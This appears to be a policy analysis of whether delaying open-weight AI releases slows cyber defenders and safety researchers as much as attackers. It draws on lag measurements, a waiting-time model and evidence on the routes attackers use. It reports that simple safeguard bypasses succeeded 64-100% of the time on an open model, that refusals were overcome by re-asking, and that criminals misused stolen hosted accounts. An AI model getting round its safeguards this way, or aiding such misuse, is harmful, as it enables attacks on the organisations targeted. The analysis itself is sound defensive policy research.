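# Does delaying open weights slow defenders and safety researchers as much as attackers?

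## The objection and the argument it answers

A large AI model is, for practical purposes, its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that turn a request into an answer. Some developers release models with "open weights", which means that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, even if the training data and code stay private. Most of the strongest models are instead available through hosted access, where the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and returns only the answers to requests that users send over the internet.

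A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, refuse requests, ban customers or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded, and users can retrain that copy until it stops refusing requests. Many people want open-weight models for legitimate reasons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An organization can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, pay only for the computing, and rely on it because no provider can change or retire its copy. Some safety research also needs the weights themselves, including some by AISI's own Model Transparency team.

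AISI has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and a closed model has always led its tests. A new capability therefore appears first in closed models, and the period before any open-weight model has it is the closed-only window. The open-weight lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a given closed model.

### The argument for a window

AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed systems. Suppose a closed model becomes good at finding software flaws. The provider gives it to people who maintain important software, and they use it to find and repair flaws. By the time an open-weight model has the same skill, there is less left to attack. The argument holds only if all of these steps happen before the open-weight model catches up.

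OpenAI made the same case on October 21, 2026, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which described a "defender's window" in which to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had used the phrase that August in *The Defender's Window*. He explained that earlier in the year OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that open-weight models with such capabilities were by then only a few months behind. OpenAI continued the practice in November, when it offered its GPT-6 Cyber model to a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

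Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that trusted organizations with access to the company's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. That figure counts flaws found, and each flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. An article in Lawfare likens restricted access to a quarantine that provides a head start, and warns that the head start is worthless if it is wasted.

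Some writers see the lag as warning time for dangers other than hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates the lag at about six months and argues that if open-weight systems turned out to be dangerous while closed ones were safe, people could use the closed systems during those months to help them prepare.

None of this shows that anyone should hold weights back, because the lag already exists and defenders can use it. The case for delay adds the claim that if a lag helps defenders, a longer one helps them more, and the objection disputes that claim.

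### The symmetric-lag objection

Many defenders and safety researchers would use open weights too. Critics argue that if these groups must wait for the weights as long as attackers do, delay slows both sides equally and achieves nothing.

Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, published one version of this in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. In *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), it argued that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders the same class of capability that attackers can use. Without open models, it said, a few wealthy organizations would hold that capability. Hugging Face added that organizations with sensitive data should generally not pass it to outside AI providers, and so need a model they can inspect, adapt and run behind their own firewall.

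It also attributed Mythos's results to a whole system that combined the model with large amounts of computing power and purpose-built software, and suggested that experts using smaller models might do similar work more cheaply. If smaller models are enough, defenders and attackers both lose less while they wait for a larger model's weights.

The industry made its case on July 24, 2026, in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft hosts. By August 3 more than 270 companies and organizations had signed. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that where attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with "comparable capabilities". But a hosted model of equal skill would meet that need for any defender able to use one, even if its weights could not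 be downloaded. To justify open weights, the signatories also argue that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that reliance on a few providers creates single points of failure.

Some of the signatories also support early access for defenders. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days and Anthropic did not. A month later, Anthropic joined Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the security firm CrowdStrike in signing *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which OpenAI published. The Irish Times reported in *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) that the companies behind this second letter said there was little time and that AI labs should provide their best models to organizations such as hospitals and infrastructure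 providers.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restriction hurts defenders more than attackers. Defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing hardware and control the software under attack. Saxe adds that AI does less for skilled, well-funded attackers because they can already break into any organization they want by traditional means. But the remedy Saxe considers obvious is wide access to closed models, with monitoring and rapid response to abuse, since attackers are unlikely to rely on a monitored service. Saxe also wants American labs to release stronger open-weight models, while accepting that these would give attackers more capability out of sight, chiefly because the alternative is Western infrastructure that runs on Chinese models. That is a serious concern about supply chains,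 but it doesn't address whether withholding weights slows defenders as much as attackers. Saxe's preference for monitored hosting suggests that withholding weights need not slow them equally.

Part of Saxe's case in July was that no sharp rise in AI-driven attacks had appeared. By the end of October, that claim was harder to make. Lambert (2026) reopened the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October". However, Lambert also saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

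Neither Hugging Face, nor Saxe, nor the signatories of the July letter measured what delay costs either side.

### Two things called delay

People use "delay" to mean both the lag that exists because developers of open-weight models trail the leaders and a developer's decision to hold back finished weights.

The clearest recent case of withholding came in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai postponed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3, citing safety. ChinaTechNews reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety to justify a late open release. The wait was short, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model a month after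 that report, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Withholding lengthens the closed-only window only when the developer leads the open-weight field. If a weaker lab had held its model back that August, attackers and defenders would both have kept using the better open-weight models already available. The lag also depends on choices, because it would disappear immediately if OpenAI or Anthropic published the weights of its best model. Governments could also lengthen it, even if no lab withheld finished weights. The July letter's signatories warn against sweeping limits on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and such limits would probably slow some of the developers who are catching up.

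The objection fits withholding best. There the weights exist, and a defender can point to the day on which they might have been available.

### How long the lag is

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures general ability with its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points.

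AISI tested only hacking. It gave each model 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It then found an earlier closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

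AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own, from first entry to final goal. One of these tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore published a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI puts less weight on the network tests because there are few of them and because the results may reflect a model's persistence at long tasks as well as its hacking skill.

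Epoch's own figure for hacking came in October 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Released | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | by September 2026 | 160 |
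| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, restricted) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | by October 2026 | 171 |

Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Epoch's four months is an average over general ability, and an open-weight model can trail further on a particular skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a lag of about seven months, for instance, on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. For the two cyber figures, AISI counts back from the open-weight model's release, while Mantell and Stewart count back from October, when they were writing. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3's score would give a lag closer to five months than seven, which is within AISI's range.

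A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability, since being four months behind matters much more when the leading models have just made a large jump than when they are not improving. AISI found that open-weight models had matched closed models released no later than February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and it declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them at the same pace. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

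AISI's figure may be slightly too long for two reasons. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, though a determined user might. It also gave the models equal amounts of text to work with, but the open-weight ones were cheaper to run, so someone with a fixed budget could afford more tries with them. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

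A larger error in the other direction makes the published lags shorter than the true lag, which runs from the day a closed model first has a capability to the day an open-weight model matches it. All these measurements start when a closed model is released, or at least when outsiders can test it, but the capability exists before that. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that OpenAI postponed its Astra model in August 2026 after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. The weeks Astra stayed inside the company are part of the true lag, but no published figure includes them. Defenders benefit from this extra time only if they can use the model during it.

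### Who is waiting

A delay can affect some attackers more than others. Sophisticated attackers are states or well-funded groups that can look for substitutes, meaning any other model or method that works well enough. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and act mainly when a capable model is cheap and easy to get. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria (2026) writes in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers want easy money and avoid extra work, and that for now years-old flaws still give them enough to exploit. Sanabria also expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job.

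The important difference among defenders is whether a provider gives them early access to a restricted model. Organizations that get it are selected defenders, and everyone else is a distributed defender, including volunteer maintainers of widely used software, small firms, hospitals and local agencies. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September 2026 to subsidized access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services, which suggests that some distributed defenders need a lot of help.

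Safety researchers outside the labs fit neither group well. Many need white-box access, which lets them read and change a model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer), whereas ordinary hosted access returns only the answer.

### What "as much" could mean

Suppose a developer holds back a model's weights for six months, and a hospital and a criminal gang would both have downloaded them on the first day.

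"As much" could mean that defenders, safety researchers and attackers all wait the same length of time. On this reading, the objection is true almost by definition, because public release happens on the same day for everyone. It would be false only if some people received the weights early.

"As much" could mean an equal loss of capability. Each side's loss is then the difference between what it could have done with the weights and what it can do with its best substitute. A hospital loses little if it can use an equally good hosted model, but it may lose nearly everything the new model offered if its rules forbid sending patient data to an outside company. The gang's loss depends on which older models it can get and whether it needed a better one.

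Or it could mean an equal effect on harm, which is presumably what a policymaker cares about. Suppose both sides lose the same capability. The gang might have used the model to attack within days, while the hospital would have needed months to repair its systems with it. An equal loss would then prevent more harm than it caused, at least while it lasted. But if the hospital did nothing with the six months, the gang would probably still attack before the repairs were finished, only later.

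People who raise the objection often show that the delay is as long for defenders as for attackers, then draw conclusions about harm. The following sections test the claims about time and harm separately for each group that has to wait.

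## Measuring delay separately for each group

The hospital and the criminal gang would both wait six months for the weights, but either might find a good enough substitute before then. The sooner one of them does, the less the delay slows it down. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this mathematically, giving each group its own waiting time.

### A random wait for a substitute

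When a laboratory withholds the weights of an AI model useful for both attack and defense, sophisticated attackers and distributed defenders each wait until they can first use an adequate substitute. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. A model that can replace the withheld one for finding software flaws may not help with breaking into a network or installing a fix.

Nobody knows how long either wait will be, so Commey treats both as random. Each group has a rate, λ (lambda), which is its chance per year of finding a substitute if it has not found one yet. A group with a rate of 0.70 per year has roughly a 6% chance of finding one in the next month. The rate never changes, so a group that has waited a year is no closer to success than it was on the first day. Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time, and its average length is 1/λ. In Commey's main example, the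 attackers' rate is 0.95, which gives an average wait of 1.05 years, and the defenders' rate is 0.70, which gives 1.43 years.

Each rate combines several routes to the capability. A group might steal the weights, train its own model on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, build something independently or download a competitor's release. It gets the capability from whichever route succeeds first, and if the routes are independent, their rates add. Suppose one route would take two years on average (a rate of 0.5 per year) and another would take four (0.25 per year). The combined rate is 0.75 per year, so the average wait is 16 months.

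Commey also explains why the groups' rates might differ. A group can raise its rate by searching harder, and it will do so if it values access highly, if searching harder works well or if it can easily spare the effort. A state intelligence agency may have all of these advantages over a volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings. But many defenders can simply subscribe to a hosted model, while an attacker may have to hide its identity. The equations apply whichever group is faster.

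The comparison of waiting times leaves out opportunistic attackers, because Commey assumes that they do not go looking for substitutes.

### What restriction costs each group

Both groups will probably get a substitute eventually, so we compare how long each has the capability. Commey adds up that time but gives later time less weight, using a discount rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 per year. At that rate, access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today.

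If a group finds a substitute at time T and keeps it, its discounted time with the capability is the integral of e^(−ρt) from T onward, which equals

e^(−ρT) / ρ

Because T is random, the next step is to average over it. For an exponential wait with rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). The group's expected discounted access under restriction, A, is therefore

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

If the lab had released the weights on the first day, T would be zero and the group would have 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. Subtracting A from 1/ρ leaves 1/(λ + ρ), which is what restriction costs the group. With Commey's example values:

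| | Sophisticated attackers | Distributed defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year (λ) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Discounted access after immediate release | 2.86 years | 2.86 years |
| Discounted access under restriction | 2.09 years | 1.90 years |
| Discounted access lost to restriction | 0.77 years | 0.95 years |

Under restriction, the attackers have about 0.18 more discounted years of access than the defenders. Commey's first result is that restriction gives sophisticated attackers more discounted access than defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. This holds because the fraction λ/(λ + ρ) increases with λ.

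If "as much" refers to time with the capability, the objection is exactly right only when the two groups' rates are equal. At the rates in the table, defenders lose about 24% more time than attackers, so the objection understates defenders' loss. If defenders were the faster group, attackers would lose more time and the objection would be wrong.

The discount rate changes the size of the gap but never which group is ahead. Without discounting, the gap would be the difference between the two groups' average waits, about 0.38 years, so a rate of 0.35 cuts it roughly in half.

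Restriction also costs attackers 0.77 discounted years, so the 0.18 years is an extra loss for defenders rather than a gain for attackers. A government might accept that larger loss for defenders if attackers would have done enough damage in the time they lost, and Commey states that the result does not make release the better policy. The rates also describe averages, so if the two waits are independent, defenders with a rate of 0.70 still find a substitute before attackers with a rate of 0.95 about 42% of the time.

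### What release adds by a given date

A policymaker may care less about total access than about who will have the capability on a particular date, such as a year from now. A group's chance of still having no substitute after time t is e^(−λt), and releasing the weights at the start would reduce that chance to zero. If the capability is worth q to the group, release adds on average

q × e^(−λt)

This is Commey's second result. With the example rates and equal usefulness, release adds 0.39q to the attackers' expected capability at one year and 0.50q to the defenders'. It adds more to defenders because they are more likely to still be waiting. This result is connected to the first because, when q is 1, the discounted sum of e^(−λt) over all future dates is 1/(λ + ρ), the loss in the table's last row.

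However, the capability may not be equally useful to both groups. In the main example, Commey sets q at 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, the formula shows release adding more to attackers for about the first seven months and more to defenders after that. Two people assessing the same release could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whom it helps more if one looks six months ahead and the other looks a year ahead.

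Commey works through two cases in which release adds more to attackers at one year.

In one, defenders are already quick, with a rate of 1.5 (an average wait of eight months), while the attackers' rate is only 0.2 (an average wait of five years). The capability is equally useful to both, with q equal to 1. After a year, release adds about 0.82 to attackers and 0.22 to defenders, so attackers gain about 3.7 times as much. This could happen if nearly every defender could use a good hosted model, and so had less need for the weights, and if providers were good at keeping attackers out. Saxe favors roughly this arrangement.

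In the other case, attackers find substitutes much faster, at a rate of 2 against the defenders' 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful to them. After a year, release adds about 0.68 to attackers and 0.61 to defenders. Most attackers would have found a substitute by then, but the few who had not would gain enough to outweigh the gains of the larger number of defenders still waiting. By the formula, the two gains become equal at about 13 months.

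Opportunistic attackers make it harder to argue for release from these results. Their rate of finding substitutes may be close to zero, in which case release adds nearly the full q on any date. If the capability were equally useful to everyone, an opportunistic attacker at the one-year mark would gain about twice as much from release as a defender with a rate of 0.70. This gain doesn't measure how much damage such attackers would do, and Commey gives each group's gain its own weight for the harm or protection it produces.

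### When one release reaches everyone

The analysis so far assumes that each group finds its substitute independently of the other. That is an odd assumption here, because an obvious substitute for a closed model is an open-weight model that anyone can download on the same day. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, and added that the same capabilities can help defenders secure their systems. Commey acknowledges that the equations rule out such shared events.

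Engineers face the same problem when one event, such as a power surge, breaks several parts of a machine at once. *Simple repair policies and decompositions for semi-coherent systems with simultaneous failures* (2026) uses a standard model for this, the Marshall-Olkin model. Shocks arrive at random, and each can hit one component or several. A component fails at the first shock that hits it. In this report, a shock is a route opening, and a component's failure is a group gaining access.

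*Impact of dependence on some multivariate risk indicators* (2015) gives the formulas for two groups. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the rates of their private routes and λ₀ the rate of a route they share. Each group's wait is exponential, with a rate equal to its private rate plus λ₀. The correlation between the two waits is λ₀/(λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂), which is also the probability that both groups get the capability at the same moment.

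Both of Commey's results still hold after this change, because each uses one group's wait at a time. If the total rates stay at 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the gap stays at 0.18 discounted years. The change does affect how long one group has the capability while the other lacks it. In a purely illustrative case where a shared open release contributes 0.60 to each group's rate, the remaining private rates are 0.35 for attackers and 0.10 for defenders.

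| | All routes independent | Shared release at a rate of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups gain access together | 0% | 57% |
| Attackers gain access first | 58% | 33% |
| Defenders gain access first | 42% | 10% |
| Discounted years in which only attackers have access | 0.452 | 0.238 |
| Discounted years in which only defenders have access | 0.269 | 0.055 |

The independent version nearly doubles the period when only attackers have the capability, which is presumably the most dangerous period. It exaggerates the period when only defenders have it by even more. This matters because Commey later uses these periods directly to rank release policies.

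Two groups that share a release can lose different amounts of access if it never arrives. In this illustration, the attackers' rate would drop from 0.95 to 0.35 and the defenders' from 0.70 to 0.10. The attackers would lose 0.66 discounted years of access. The defenders would lose 1.27, almost twice as much, because they had so little else to fall back on.

A constant rate also describes a planned release poorly. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27, according to Commey. Each day brought people waiting for those weights closer to getting them. When a lab postpones a release by a month, it moves a date, so the delay is easier to follow with dates than with rates.

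Using one rate for all defenders also hides how much their waits vary. An average wait of 1.43 years could mean that most defenders wait about that long, or that half wait a month and the other half wait two years and nine months.

### An invented example with five actors

The following example is invented. A closed model gains a new hacking skill in month 0, and another lab plans to publish open weights with the same skill in month 6. Five actors want a model with this skill, some to use the skill and one to study it, and each can start on the day it gets access.

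- A software company belongs to the provider's early-access program and gets the model immediately.
- A criminal group breaks into other people's hosted accounts and has the skill working for it by month 3.
- An opportunistic attacker will not go to that trouble and waits for a free download.
- An outside interpretability lab, which studies how models work internally, needs the weights. Its only other route is a research agreement that would give it access in month 10.
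- A hospital's rules bar it from hosted models. A supplier could install a private copy on the hospital's own machines in month 9.

Each actor starts on the earliest date that any of its routes allows. The last three columns of the table give that date if the lab publishes the weights as planned, a month late or six months late.

| Actor | Best route apart from the open release | Start if release is in month 6 | Start if release is in month 7 | Start if release is in month 12 |
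|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-access partner | Month 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group misusing hosted accounts | Month 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic attacker | None | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Interpretability lab | Month 10 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Hospital | Month 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Withholding the weights for a month does not delay the software company or the criminal group. It delays the opportunistic attacker, the interpretability lab and the hospital by exactly one month each, because the open release was their earliest route. The objection that withholding slows defenders and researchers as much as attackers is therefore correct for those three, but it fails for the software company and the criminal group, which are also a defender and an attacker. Whether withholding delays an actor depends on more than which side the actor is on.

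With a six-month delay, the opportunistic attacker waits the full six months longer, but the lab waits only four and the hospital three, because they get access through other routes first. A short delay can therefore hold up several actors equally, while a longer one most affects whoever has no alternative. Here that is the attacker, but only because the example gives the lab and the hospital other routes. Without the supplier, the hospital would also wait the full six months.

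The release of GLM-5.3 partly fit this pattern. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, who were in the same position as the software company. The delay set back people who needed those particular weights by the full two weeks, but it didn't affect anyone who already had an adequate hosted model.

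The line for the criminal group is the most doubtful in the table. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. But that does not show that such groups can reach the newest capability. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and its misuse cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. If the new skill exists only in the best-guarded models, stolen accounts are not an adequate substitute for open weights. The group would then have to wait for the open release, like the opportunistic attacker, and withholding would delay the group by a month. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected, so the access such groups actually have is uncertain.

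The example also assumes that everyone can use the weights on the day they appear. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized AI chips for running Kimi K3, which few hospitals have. Commey allows for this in an extension that gives each group its own lag between release and use. If the invented hospital needed four months to set up a downloaded model, it would have the model running in month 10 after an on-time release. The supplier's copy would arrive in month 9, so withholding the weights for a month would not delay the hospital.

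### The missing measurements

Commey used illustrative parameter values in the main example and estimated none of them from data. The paper lists six quantities that the model needs but nobody has measured. They include the time sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route, and the time and cost for different kinds of defenders to get one they can legally use.

Commey therefore tests attackers' rates from 0.3 to 3 times the defenders' rate. If the defenders' rate stays at 0.70, the first result ranges from 0.83 more discounted years of access for defenders to 0.54 more for attackers. So the equations cannot show whether restriction delays attackers or defenders more until someone estimates the rates.

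The lags that AISI and Epoch AI measured don't provide those rates, because neither lag shows when a particular hospital or criminal group could use a model. Using one of these lags as the average wait for everyone would give attackers and defenders the same rate, which would assume the objection is correct instead of testing it.

Those lags raise a doubt about the illustrative values, because both of Commey's average waits are longer than a year and open-weight models have recently caught up in about half that time. If a shared open release with an average wait of six months, a rate of 2 per year, were added to the routes in Commey's example, the total rates would be 2.95 for attackers and 2.70 for defenders. The gap between the two groups would shrink from 0.18 discounted years to about 0.025, or nine days. Frequent open-weight releases that everyone could use would greatly reduce the advantage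 attackers get from their other routes.

That calculation may be too optimistic about future releases, because an open-weight model might take longer to match a large jump such as Mythos Preview. It also leaves out defenders who cannot run a large model at all. Accounting for either would widen the gap again. Still, the calculation suggests that the attackers' advantage depends heavily on how often they get a substitute well before the next public release, and on how many defenders can use that release.

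Commey proposes recording four dates for every model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when the weights were published, and when each kind of user could start using it. Weight release dates are usually easy to find. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish the weights of its largest version. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI released the weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced each model, and Kimi K3's weights followed 11 days after its announcement. Five releases are too few to estimate any rate, and none of these dates shows when a hospital had a model running or when a criminal group got around the delay.

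## How attackers obtain capability while weights are withheld

Threat reports and tests of open-weight models give some idea of which routes work and for whom, though they can't supply the rates that Commey's equations need. An attacker can misuse a hosted model, train another model on its answers, steal the weights, download a rival's open release, or run a weaker open model inside better software. A state agency could try all five, while a lone criminal is limited to those that need no research staff.

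### Misusing hosted models

An attacker can misuse a hosted model without buying hardware, by opening an account under a false identity or stealing someone else's. But the provider keeps records, and Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that these put attackers off, because even one who got past the provider's checks risked revealing methods, goals and targets to defenders later. Saxe thinks this helped limit attackers' use of AI agents until June 2026, when GLM-5.2 gave them a capable model they could run in private.

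The records did not deter everyone. Saxe's post mentions Anthropic's report on the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign, and the criminals who stole a customer's access key kept using it for about three weeks. Spies are serious attackers, so some serious attackers accept monitoring. But the public knows about both cases because Anthropic could review its users' past activity, which is the risk Saxe describes. The evidence fits a modest version of Saxe's claim, that monitoring discourages serious attackers but does not stop all of them.

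Threat reports can't show how common hosted misuse is compared with private use of open weights, because a provider sees only its own customers, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with any provider. Providers' reports would therefore describe mostly hosted misuse even if most attackers used something else. There is some evidence of private use. In October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body, pointed to reports of attackers installing open-weight models in hijacked cloud accounts, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The account owners presumably had to pay for the computing the attackers used.

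Hosted access also tends to give an attacker less capability than the provider's best models have. OpenAI and Anthropic make organizations register before using the models most capable of exploiting software, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, and they put safeguards on the models they offer more widely. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues found that simple ways of getting around safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude models with their safeguards on. The difference is very large, although Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and a skilled attacker would try more than simple techniques.

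CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the leading American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Someone with a stolen account gets the ordinary version, which will block some of the same work. The lead of closed models over open-weight ones is therefore smaller for attackers than the scores suggest, and a new open release is more useful to them.

### Distillation and theft

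Distillation is a route for AI developers, because it requires a very large number of requests to the stronger model and then the expense of training another one. The case in Anthropic's misuse report shows that it does happen. But a ransomware gang has little reason to do this when it can wait for someone else's model. Distillation probably helps most attackers only indirectly, when a lab uses it to catch up and then publishes the weights, which defenders can also use.

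It is uncertain how much distillation contributed to the capabilities of Chinese open-weight models. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for that model's strength is that Z.ai is very good at building models and has worked on this line longer than almost anyone in the industry. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. If that training produced most of the model's hacking skill, a ban on distillation would not lengthen the open-weight lag by much.

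Theft would give an attacker the withheld model itself, free of the provider's monitoring. The file need not be large. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a portable hard drive, although the leading closed models may be much bigger. But probably only a state agency or an insider could get into a leading lab to copy the file. Evidence of theft is hard to find because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet.

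Leaks are easier to notice than quiet thefts. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody had put them online for anyone to download. A leak like that gives attackers and defenders access at the same time. A quiet theft weakens the case for delay more, because one attacker gets the weights while every defender who needs them keeps waiting, though very few attackers could carry one out.

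### Rival open releases

For most attackers, the easiest route is to download a model that another lab has already released. The weights are free, but running them costs money. Saxe estimated that GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, which are Nvidia data-center chips, and expected compressed versions to need less hardware. Attackers without the hardware may be able to pay someone else to run the model. Saxe predicted that criminals would start selling access to open-weight models they host themselves, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

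Once a model is running, it is cheap to use. AISI compared costs on the hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar skill | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker running the model on private hardware would pay a different amount. Still, if a task costs a few dollars, the price will not stop even a poor attacker. Refusals were also a minor obstacle, since DeepSeek V4-Pro declined tasks only occasionally and AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

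A delay in releasing weights is meant to hold attackers back only for months. How much capability they lose in that time depends on how much better the withheld model is than the best one they can already download. An article in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", which is probably right over several years, because open-weight models have kept catching up with older closed ones.

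### What GLM-5.3 added

Comparing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 gives a rough measure of that difference, because attackers could already download GLM-5.2 during the two weeks in August when Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 close to the older Opus 4.6 at hacking, as AISI did on its short tasks. On a set of hard hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, against 48% for Opus 4.8, 66% for Claude Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5. Early reports had suggested that it was close to the best closed models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described its abilities as an agent as rivaling those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost, and Saxe relayed similar opinions.

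Another of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. It then has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The test runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves, with all 16 given for making V8 execute any code the attacker chooses.

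Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the same test on both GLM models and published the results on October 30, 2026. The table's last column gives the number of flaws on which a model reached the highest of five levels, where the exploit controls what V8 does next.

| Model | Share of points, CAISI | Share of points, Japan's institute | Flaws at highest level, Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 21% | 21% | 0 of 41 |
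| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38% | 33% | 1 of 41 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 41% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, restricted) | 57% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | about 61% | 52% | 8 of 41 |

According to 日本時事新聞, CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 comes from a later assessment that counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, so it may be high compared with CAISI's other figures. The Japanese institute allowed one attempt. Even so, both institutes found a big improvement, and on this test GLM-5.3 was in the same range as Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues also concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a free competitor as dangerous, but two public institutes measured much the same thing.

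GLM-5.2 was therefore a poor substitute for GLM-5.3 at writing exploits, so the two-week delay did withhold some capability from attackers who had only the older model. That capability was also cheap to use. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws cost $679 and took about 74 hours. Seven of the resulting exploits could execute any code, which works out to about $97 each.

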